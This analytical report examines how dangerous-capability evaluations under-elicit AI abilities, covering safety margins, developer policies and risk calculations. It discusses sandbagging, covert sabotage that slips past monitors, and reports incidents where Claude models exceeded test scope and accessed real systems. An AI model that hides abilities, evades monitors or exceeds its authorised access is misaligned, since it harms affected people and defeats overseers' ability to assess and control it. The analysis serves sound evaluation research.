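Other assessments also distinguish verifiable tasks from other tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it found a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this finding mainly on one model-training task and on information from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several measures, but cautioned that the same may not be true for tasks with hard-to-verify answers.

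Overstatement may not explain the whole difference. No program can grade an evaluation design, so developers can't easily use reward training on such work, and models may be better at it than anyone has yet trained them to show. Weak results on judgement are evidence against reading a software time horizon as a measure of general ability, but they are poor evidence that models can't do these tasks.

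### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Two developers now publish figures on how well agents handle the work that employees actually give them. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The newsletter The Rundown AI describes an OpenAI report with data from August, in which a person had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That report's success charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

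In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues that the 80% time horizons Faisal reports fall far below what benchmarks imply. Faisal gives about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Benchmark extrapolations for the same models are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam also estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. That implies a central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, so the adjustment makes some difference but doesn't close the gap.

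For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into a METR-style horizon, so the figure is not a direct METR measurement. In an addendum, Naam discusses three objections: that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

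Impossible tasks could greatly distort the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the requests at every length can't succeed, because the idea is bad or the data doesn't exist. An agent has to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon shrinks to very short tasks. METR describes an extreme case in which 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, so every model's 99% horizon is zero. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, eight to ten times its 80% horizon, if both figures describe the same sort of work.

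METR and the companies may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, so its two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the code might need 30 minutes. If the companies count an experienced employee's time, the same task would be four times as long on METR's scale.

Some of Naam's gap may also be ability that everyday use doesn't elicit. Employees presumably give agents ordinary, sometimes vague instructions, whereas Cotra credits agents' success on the compiler and other large projects to very precise specifications.

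None of these objections obviously accounts for a factor of 33, and Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a bad guide to the length of ordinary jobs an agent can finish unaided. But METR already expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, even though the model can program. The internal figures are more relevant to whether AI can automate AI research. The benchmark may be the better guide to misuse, because a hacker can choose a target that suits the model and write careful instructions.

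### Credit for the best of several attempts

Testers often count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours (74%) at least some of the time, but only four (21%) reliably.

The difference isn't always so large, because a model tends to succeed or fail at the same tasks each time. If a model had an independent 50% chance of success in every run, six runs at each task would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. GPT-5 failed every run at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so extra runs could raise its score only to about two thirds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same tendency across 26 models and 228 METR tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome. That figure would have been about 60%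 if the runs had been independent and the usual fitted curve had been correct.

Whether testers should give credit for a single success depends on the harm. An attacker might use Larch to look for an unknown flaw in a copy of some software at home, where nobody notices failed attempts and the attacker can check whether a flaw is real. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw, which may work against every machine running the software. Marking Larch down for unreliability would be a mistake in this case. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the broader point that for goals such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all is transformative.

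Suppose an attack on a live network takes ten steps and Larch gets each one right 80% of the time. If a single failure ends the attack, Larch succeeds 11% of the time. If it can see each failure and try every step up to three times, it succeeds 92% of the time. So the number of steps matters less than whether Larch can see its mistakes, which are often not visible in a biology laboratory, and whether it can try again. A model acting against its own developer may get only one try, because the developer could shut it down after the first.

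A long attack requires very high reliability when retries aren't possible, and testers can't measure such reliability well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

### Practice networks without defenders

AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, had no active defenders. Defenders of a real network may notice a strange login, cut off the machine and change the passwords, which undoes steps the model has already completed.

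Suppose an attack takes 1,000 commands and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting someone who then stops it. About 37% of attacks would finish unnoticed, so Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 would fall to about 1 in 9. These detection odds are invented, and nobody yet knows how large the real correction is. For a small utility that nobody monitors at night, the correction would be close to zero.

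### How precise the time horizons are

Time horizons have their own errors, and two re-analyses from late 2026 estimate the size of some of them. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

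Frontier models passed that range long ago. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay regular for tasks longer than those in the current collection, which go up to about 30 hours. If it has another flat stretch there, a model's horizon could jump without much new ability, while a steep stretch would hide real progress.

The human times are uncertain too. METR used expert estimates for the 29% of its 228 tasks that had no valid measurements, and most of the times in the November 2026 collection are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The estimated rate of progress was robust, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were less so. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference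 between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

Accounting for failed human attempts makes models look more capable. METR averages the times of only the successful attempts, so a task that several people failed looks shorter than it should. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

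### Which errors offset weak elicitation

An inflated score offsets the elicitation gap only if whatever inflated it would be missing in a real attack. Cheating and leaked answers meet this condition, since the water utility has no log file containing the hidden string. But a careful tester removes their effect before reporting a score. A developer who has already cut Larch's score from 14 to 12 can't subtract the same two exercises again to make up for poor prompting.

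Active defenders offset the elicitation gap more directly, because they are most likely to interrupt the long runs that large token budgets allow. A developer can count on this only if it has evidence about the targets' defenses, and it doesn't help against an attacker who finds a flaw offline and uses it once. A model's unreliability offsets the gap only for attacks that can't be retried.

Overstatement from automatic marking offsets very little of the elicitation gap for hacking, because an attacker on a real computer can also see whether the attack worked. It offsets more of the gap for AI research and laboratory biology, because a good score on checkable questions may not carry over to work that requires judgement or physical skill. However, testers are also least able to tell whether they have seen a model's best on that kind of work.

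Uncertainty in time horizons does not offset elicitation gaps, because the true horizon could be higher or lower than the estimate. If a developer measures a two-hour horizon and its threshold is four hours, an underestimate by a factor of 2.3 would mean the true horizon is 4.6 hours, which would overturn the safety verdict even without a better scaffold.

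## The margins that developers and governments use

Developers have four main ways to allow for a score that understates a model's capabilities. They can act before the score reaches the dangerous level, require a minimum elicitation effort, let each verdict expire, or treat the model as if it had already crossed the threshold.

How well a trigger works depends on how accurately the developer has estimated the elicitation gap. Larch scored 14 and its threshold is 24. Suppose the developer sets a trigger at 18 and adds safeguards to any model that reaches it, so Larch passes. A model with the highest passing score, 17, could be able to solve six more exercises than it did and still be below the threshold. But a change of scaffold worth 28 percentage points, the largest difference Starace found, would add eleven exercises. To allow for that, the developer would have to set the trigger at 13,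 and Larch would fail.

Requiring a set amount of effort in testing changes the score rather than the trigger. Suppose the developer must fine-tune Larch on a few exercises and allow 50 million tokens per attempt, and the score rises to 20. Less ability now remains hidden, so the developer needs a smaller margin above the score. The developer chose a trigger of 13 to make up for testing with a single scaffold, so keeping it there would count part of the gap twice.

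An expiry date allows for improvement after the test, as with the quarterly tests of Larch described earlier, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the test itself. If the testers use the same poor scaffold in January and July, both scores will be too low.

Finally, the developer might decide that it can't tell whether Larch's true score is 14 or 25, and treat Larch as if it had reached the threshold of 24. The developer would then check customers' identities and block requests to attack networks, which would also inconvenience honest security researchers. It would no longer need to know the exact size of the gap, at least until Larch approached the next threshold, but the verdict would depend on whether the safeguards work.

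### Early margins with figures attached

METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, published in March 2024 with its elicitation guidelines, required testers to deal with a model's spurious failures and then add a margin for what later elicitation might bring out. METR's GPT-4 experiment suggests how large that margin might need to be. On Larch's test, the gain from OpenAI's own training would come to ten exercises, and the gain from METR's scaffolds to about three. Testers therefore need a much larger margin for a half-trained model than for one that is ready for release.

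Anthropic's earlier testing method also used specific figures. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a sixfold buffer and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation. The buffer was in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic meant its tests to give a warning while a model would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

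Anthropic also planned to test again after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months, which it later extended to six months. People sometimes mistake this fourfold testing interval for the company's safety buffer, which was sixfold. A model that only just passed could use four times as much effective compute by its next test and would still need 1.5 times as much again to become dangerous.

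In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules in their first year. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking for step-by-step working or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, it had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on rough ones. Anthropic judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and that none of the lapses had made its models much less safe.

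That may be right, but the omissions were large compared with the sixfold margin. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, having the model work step by step improved results on several benchmarks as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold. On tasks like those, leaving out that one prompting technique would have used up the whole margin.

Anthropic then dropped both figures and instead required testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It said that it aspired to a precise buffer but that the science of evaluations was not yet mature enough to support one. By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, a distance the policy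 did not quantify.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

### What the companies promise now

Anthropic's current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets no numerical buffer or minimum elicitation effort, and it mentions elicitation only in its changelog. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed,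 it must publish such an analysis within 30 days.

This is still a re-testing rule, but a judgement about what counts as "significantly" has replaced the fourfold trigger. The policy requires a full external review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research. If poor elicitation led Anthropic to place a model below the threshold by mistake, the policy would not require the review most likely to catch that mistake. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can still ask for a review, and Anthropic has sought reviews that the rule didn't require.

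A margin also matters less if little happens when a model uses it up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current policy commits it to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all relevant competitors can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. It may still pause in other situations. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

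Like Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It says so in the April 2025 version of its rules, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI planned to run automated tests often and more rigorous "deep dives" less often. The automated tests have indicator thresholds. A model that reaches one may have reached the real capability threshold, so OpenAI investigates further. Its testers are supposed to approximate what the adversary in each scenario could extract, including by using a version of the model that rarely refuses.

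OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI said this framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

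Google DeepMind makes the most explicit use of a trigger. The September 2025 version of its framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. The company runs "early warning" evaluations that are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Larch would be in the same position if it scored 19 with a trigger at 18 and a critical level of 24. The alert prompts more testing and preparation, but the developer can still defend a verdict that the model is below the critical level. The company also tries to test models with suitable scaffolds, because people will later build scaffolds around them.

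None of the three companies publishes a general figure for how far below a threshold a model has to be. Anthropic had one, a sixfold buffer, but dropped it after finding that it couldn't measure the distance reliably. That was honest about the state of the science, but it made the commitment harder to check. Outsiders could ask whether Anthropic's tests established the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic's own review found a domain where they didn't, but nobody can identify a comparable breach of "sufficiently far away" because the phrase sets no measurable limit.

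### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about elicitation than the companies' policies. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models.

Signatories must evaluate their models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The code lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjustments to test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools as ways to do this. Testers must match both the elicitation that people misusing the model could realistically achieve and the context in which the developer expects people to use it, for example by using the same kind of scaffold.

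Larch's test would probably fall short. The developer did no fine-tuning and put in far less work than one determined attacker could in a year. The two-million-token limit would also be hard to defend, because AISI found many late successes with larger budgets.

The code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, errors in the assessment itself, and safeguards that work less well than expected. The code gives under-elicitation as an example of an assessment error. The margin therefore covers roughly the gap between measured and reachable ability, plus an allowance for the safeguards.

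The code requires only an "appropriate" margin and doesn't specify its size, so two signatories with the same score could choose very different margins. The duty is useful mainly because a regulator can ask a company what margin it chose and why, and a company that never estimated its elicitation gap would have no good answer.

### Thresholds that moved before the August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic had changed two of its thresholds shortly before that date.

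In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for the whole process from designing an agent to spreading it. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it has in mind.

The other change, on 8 July, concerned the threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress as a whole becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much, and automated research is plausibly part of the reason.

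Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If progress normally multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. The July revision settled a case the earlier wording had left open. If progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year for other reasons, and AI tools bring it back up to 9, the tools have doubled what the pace would otherwise have been. But the overall pace is no faster than before, so the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway process, and that a steady overall pace gives no reason to expect one.

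That reasoning is defensible, but the timing made the verdict harder to interpret. A company can widen its margin by moving the threshold or by finding that the model is weaker, and the company moved this one a week before the date the report covers. METR still thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, so its agreement can't have rested only on the models being below that threshold.

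The pace-based criterion also gives little early warning, because researchers can observe a change in the pace of progress only after the model has begun to contribute to it, whereas they can measure a model's hacking score before anyone uses it. The policy does allow Anthropic to act when it expects the doubling, without waiting to observe it, and suggests that earlier and easier thresholds may be worth adding.

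Tests that models already pass can't show how much stronger a newer model is. For Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally, the company said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Larch and its successor both solved 40 of 40 exercises, more elicitation couldn't raise either score, and the developer would need harder exercises or a different kind of evidence to compare them.

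### The claim about covert capabilities

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains the clearest inability argument. The threat is that a model with wide access inside an AI company or another important organisation could sabotage the organisation's work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The report divides the case against this into eight claims.

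| Claim | Conclusion | Main kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Alignment |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely | Alignment |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Alignment |
| 5 | Mitigations are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and safeguards |
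| 6 | Mitigations are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Monitoring and safeguards |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Supports the other claims |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low | Separate threat |

Covert capabilities are, roughly, abilities to do harm without anyone noticing, such as slipping a flaw past both a human reviewer and an automated monitor. Evidence about them is harder to collect than evidence about hacking. The developer can give a model a secret side task and count how often a monitor misses it, but the result depends on how hard the model tries and how well the testers elicit its best attempt. Clymer's warning about sandbagging, that testers may not notice a score that is too low, applies here too.

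The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Anthropic also says that capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale, that models might recognise evaluations more often than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment could be more harmful and harder to find than expected.

The verdict is structured so that it depends mostly on alignment and safeguards. Only the first of the eight claims is about inability, and it takes up about nine pages, compared with about 17 for the three claims about alignment and ten for the two about mitigation. Page counts are a crude measure of an argument's weight, but the wording of the claims supports the same conclusion. The word "unlikely" in the first claim allows for a model that does have strong covert capabilities, and the later claims are meant to cover that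 case.

They don't cover it independently, though. Monitoring catches a model only if the model can't evade it, so covert capabilities stronger than Anthropic believes would also weaken claims 5 and 6. They could weaken the alignment claims as well. Claim 3 rests partly on the argument that Anthropic's alignment assessment would probably have revealed severe misalignment, and a model that is good at concealment is more likely to pass such an assessment.

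Anthropic also supports Claim 3 with three kinds of evidence that don't come from testing a model's present behaviour: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes that it designed to be adversarial, and an examination of how it trained the models in question. On their own, these support conclusions no stronger than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic means them to support "very unlikely" when combined with the alignment assessment, which works only if they don't all fail for the same reason. An elicitation gap would weaken the evidence about training less than it would weaken the rest, because that evidence doesn't depend on getting a model to perform at its best.

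Anthropic claims only that its mitigations are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in the case of unknown pervasive misalignment. Its safety argument for that case therefore relies mostly on claim 3 and on the models' limited ability to act covertly, so the elicitation gap matters most where the safeguards are weakest.

### A verdict that rests on safeguards

For help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, by contrast, Anthropic has acted since releasing Claude Opus 4 as if a model might have crossed the relevant threshold. It promises in its policy to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced then. A better scaffold that made a model more useful to a novice wouldn't directly overturn the safety verdict if filters still blocked the novice's requests.

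The August report disclosed that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' exchanges with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Next Web considers this the most serious disclosure in the report. Contractors are a much smaller and more traceable group than the public, so the lapse probably added less risk than the number of chats suggests. But the protection was weaker than the policy described for eleven months, and no capability evaluation would have revealed it.

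According to the same article, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Neither rating has a published probability, so it is hard to tell how much less confident the company became.

### What evaluation reports leave out

In mid-2025 AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks how AI companies handle safety, argued that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly didn't support their conclusions. The companies often reported that a model did well on dangerous tasks and then stated that it was safe, without saying what score would have changed their minds. It also argued that the companies elicited capabilities poorly and published too little for outsiders to judge how large the shortfall was.

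These two omissions make each other worse. If Larch's developer published only the score of 14, readers couldn't tell whether the threshold was 15 or 35. If it also published the threshold but left out the two-million-token limit, they would see a margin of ten exercises but wouldn't know how much of it better elicitation might use up.

Practice has improved in some respects. Anthropic now sets out its claims and their limitations in one place, and outside reviewers comment on them in public. The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of such reports but says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they are valuable, because Anthropic revealed alarming information it didn't have to disclose. That judgement assumes the company isn't leaving out something worse.

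The reviews relied on very different levels of access to non-public information. For the February 2026 report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages redacted from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the August report, METR received extensive non-public data and agreed that the risk was low, though not with every step of the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less information for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication review.

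The thresholds are also hard to pin down. OpenAI kept its internal biology thresholds for gpt-oss private, and in February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it also wrote the kind of sabotage risk report that crossing it would have required, and promised one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This margin of the fourth kind didn't require an exact score.

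### METR's checklist for GPT-5

When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it tried another way of dealing with what outside testers can't see. It asked OpenAI to confirm an assurance checklist, a set of statements that had to be true for METR's interpretation of its results to be correct.

The statements covered possible causes of an elicitation gap that only the developer would know about. For example, METR wanted assurance that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would make its test scores misleadingly low, and that OpenAI knew of no important area where the model did much better than METR's results suggested. METR also asked about the training of the model's written reasoning, because it relied on that reasoning to look for signs of sandbagging.

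An outside tester of Larch could use a similar list:

- Has anyone at the company got Larch to solve more than 14 of these exercises, or harder ones like them?
- Did Larch's training include exercises of this kind, or penalise solving them?
- Does the version under test have the same weights as the one the company will release?
- Does the company have a scaffold that it hasn't shared with the testers?

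Answering these questions would take an informed employee perhaps an hour, and one answer could be more useful than another week of testing. For example, if an engineer's private scaffold had already reached 22, the testers would learn that without having to rediscover it.

The checklist can't reveal gaps that the developer doesn't know about, such as those created by techniques invented later or hidden by a model that has deceived everyone. It also relies on the developer to investigate thoroughly and answer honestly. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's GPT-5 report before publication, which limited the exercise's independence. But a company takes a clearer risk by signing a specific false statement than by publishing a vague report, and a refusal to confirm a statement is also informative.

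### The cost of realistic testing

Matching an attacker's effort also means matching the attacker's working conditions, which can be dangerous. In its cyber tests in summer 2026, AISI gave models access to the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' filters, as trusted testers commonly do, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The tests compared two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs.

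In nine of the 43 runs covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and internet access is no longer standard in its cyber testing. At the start of October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

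Both the pause and the new restrictions weaken elicitation. While a test is on hold, nobody learns whether new models have become more dangerous. When it resumes without the internet, a model can't look up a newly published flaw, download a tool or read the manual for unfamiliar software. If Larch would solve 20 exercises with a browser and 14 without one, removing the browser widens the gap by six exercises, and the developer has to widen the margin below its threshold by the same amount.

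Testers can recover some of the loss by giving models a stored copy of relevant websites and software packages inside the isolated network. The copy would cover most of what an attacker looks up for a familiar kind of target. It would help less with a long attack on an unusual target, because testers would have to guess in advance what the model might need.

Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations built by one outside partner. The set-up was supposed to have no internet access, and the models had been told so, but a configuration error left it connected.

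These cases took a lot of work to find. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. It found the fourth in a further set of transcripts, which it discovered only while gathering material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

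A smaller company or a new government institute might not be able to check its tests so thoroughly. It could reasonably choose weaker elicitation in a more tightly closed environment, as long as it compensated with a wider margin in its verdict. The larger risk is that testers restrict a test for good safety reasons and then compare its scores with a threshold they set for the unrestricted version.

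## Calculating how much confidence to subtract

If a developer doesn't know the size of the elicitation gap but has a view about how likely different sizes are, it can still estimate how often a verdict like Larch's would be wrong. The numbers in this calculation don't describe any real model and are useful mainly for seeing which assumptions change the answer.

Suppose Larch's developer measures its 50% time horizon on hacking tasks at 2 hours, and judges that a model becomes dangerous at some longer horizon. Call the measured horizon M, the threshold T, and the gap G, expressed as a multiplier. Larch is really above the threshold if M × G exceeds T, so

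P(above) = P(G > T/M)

The developer now needs a distribution for G. Because the gap is a multiplier, a natural choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of G follows a bell curve. The median and 90th percentile are enough to determine it. The developer could set the median at 2, which gives further effort an even chance of at least doubling the horizon, and the 90th percentile at 7, the factor by which AISI's hacking horizons grew when it allowed more tokens.

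A bell curve's 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation here is (ln 7 − ln 2) / 1.28, or 0.98. The gap has to exceed 4 to cross the 8-hour threshold. That point is (ln 4 − ln 2) / 0.98, or 0.71 standard deviations above the middle, and about 24% of a bell curve lies beyond it.

| Threshold | Gap that would reach it | Chance of being above (90th percentile 7) | Chance of being above (90th percentile 20) |
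|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.5 | 62% | 56% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 24% | 35% |
| 32 hours | 16 | 1.7% | 12% |

The last column keeps the median at 2 but raises the 90th percentile to 20. A developer might prefer this column if, for example, the testers had skipped fine-tuning.

At 3 hours an ordinary gap overturns the verdict, so the test gives the verdict little support under either assumption. (The chance falls slightly in the last column because a wider curve also puts more weight on very small gaps.) At 32 hours only a rare gap overturns it, and the chance rises about sevenfold when the assumed tail gets longer. The elicitation gap matters most near the threshold, while far from it the chance of overturning the verdict depends on the tail of the distribution, which is mostly guesswork. A 1.7% chance is about one in 60, so it would take hundreds of re-tests on randomly chosen models to see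 such a gap more than a few times.

The curve also assigns some probability to gaps below 1, although extra effort can't lower the best a model can do. This doesn't affect these results, since every threshold in the table is above the measured horizon. A more serious simplification is treating equal ratios between time horizons as equal steps in ability, which they may not be because the scale is uneven.

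### From a threshold to a catastrophe

A model above the threshold causes a catastrophe only if someone misuses it or it misbehaves, the safeguards fail, and the target is vulnerable. A model below the threshold isn't perfectly safe either. If q₁ is the chance of catastrophe from a model above the threshold and q₀ the chance from one below, then

P(catastrophe) = q₀ + P(above) × (q₁ − q₀)

The last term is the confidence to subtract. Let q₁ be 10% and q₀ be 0.5%. A developer that took Larch's score at face value would put the danger at 0.5%. With the shorter tail, the danger is 0.5% + 0.24 × 9.5%, or about 2.8%, for the 8-hour threshold and about 0.7% for the 32-hour threshold. With the longer tail, these figures rise to 3.8% and 1.7%.

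In the 8-hour case, confidence that there will be no catastrophe drops from 99.5% to 97.2%, which means the probability of catastrophe rises more than fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.8%.

The subtraction is also small when crossing the threshold adds little danger, which should be the case for an early warning threshold. This is why METR's two findings about Anthropic's July models are consistent. If there were a 50% chance that a model had crossed the threshold, and crossing raised the danger from 0.5% to 1%, the overall danger would be only 0.75%.

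The same formula gives the size of the margin. If the developer will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, P(above) can be no more than (1 − 0.5) / 9.5, or 5.3%. The threshold then has to be at least about 10 times the measured horizon with the shorter tail (20 hours for Larch) and about 37 times with the longer one (73 hours). If the developer will accept only a 0.4% chance, no margin is wide enough, because even a model known to be below the threshold carries a 0.5% risk. Better elicitation can't reduce that risk, so the developer would need stronger safeguards or a lower threshold.

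### Overstated scores, noise and sandbagging

An overstated score shifts the curve down. Suppose Larch's 2-hour horizon is probably twice what it could manage against a real network, and the developer is 80% sure that the score is overstated by a factor of between 1 and 4. The median correction is a factor of 1, because the typical elicitation gap and the typical overstatement cancel. The chance that Larch's real horizon is above an 8-hour threshold falls from 24% to 11%. The developer can't use this correction if it has already removed the overstatement from the score.

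Random measurement error, by contrast, widens the curve without shifting it. This still weakens a verdict when the threshold is far above the measured horizon. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that its measured horizon is within a factor of two of the right value. The chance that the horizon is above the 8-hour threshold rises only from 24% to 27%, but the chance that it is above the 32-hour threshold nearly doubles, from 1.7% to 3.1%.

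Sandbagging fits this curve badly, because a model that deliberately hides an ability could hide a little or a lot. It makes more sense to treat it as a separate possibility. If there is a 2% chance that Larch sandbagged, and a 90% chance that a sandbagging Larch is above the threshold, then

P(above) = 0.98 × P(above without sandbagging) + 0.02 × 0.9

This raises the chance only from 24% to 25% for the 8-hour threshold, but doubles it to 3.4% for the 32-hour threshold. A developer with a borderline score should therefore worry mainly about ordinary poor elicitation, while one with a very low score should worry relatively more about deception.

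### Several tests that share a weakness

Developers rarely rely on one test. How much more confident they should be when a model passes ten tests rather than one depends on whether all ten could miss a capability for the same reason.

Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that Larch is above the threshold, and each test has a 30% chance of missing it if so. After one test in which Larch shows no dangerous ability, the chance is

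(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) = 11%

If two more tests also find nothing, and the errors of all three are independent, they would all miss a dangerous Larch only 2.7% of the time, so the chance that Larch is dangerous falls to about 1%.

Now suppose all the tests use one scaffold, and there is a 25% chance that this scaffold hides Larch's ability completely. Each test still misses a dangerous Larch 30% of the time, but the tests share most of those misses. If three tests find nothing, the chance that Larch is dangerous is 9.7%. It is still 9.7% after a thousand, because more tests in the same scaffold can't show whether it hides the ability. One test in a very different scaffold would help more than adding tests in this one.

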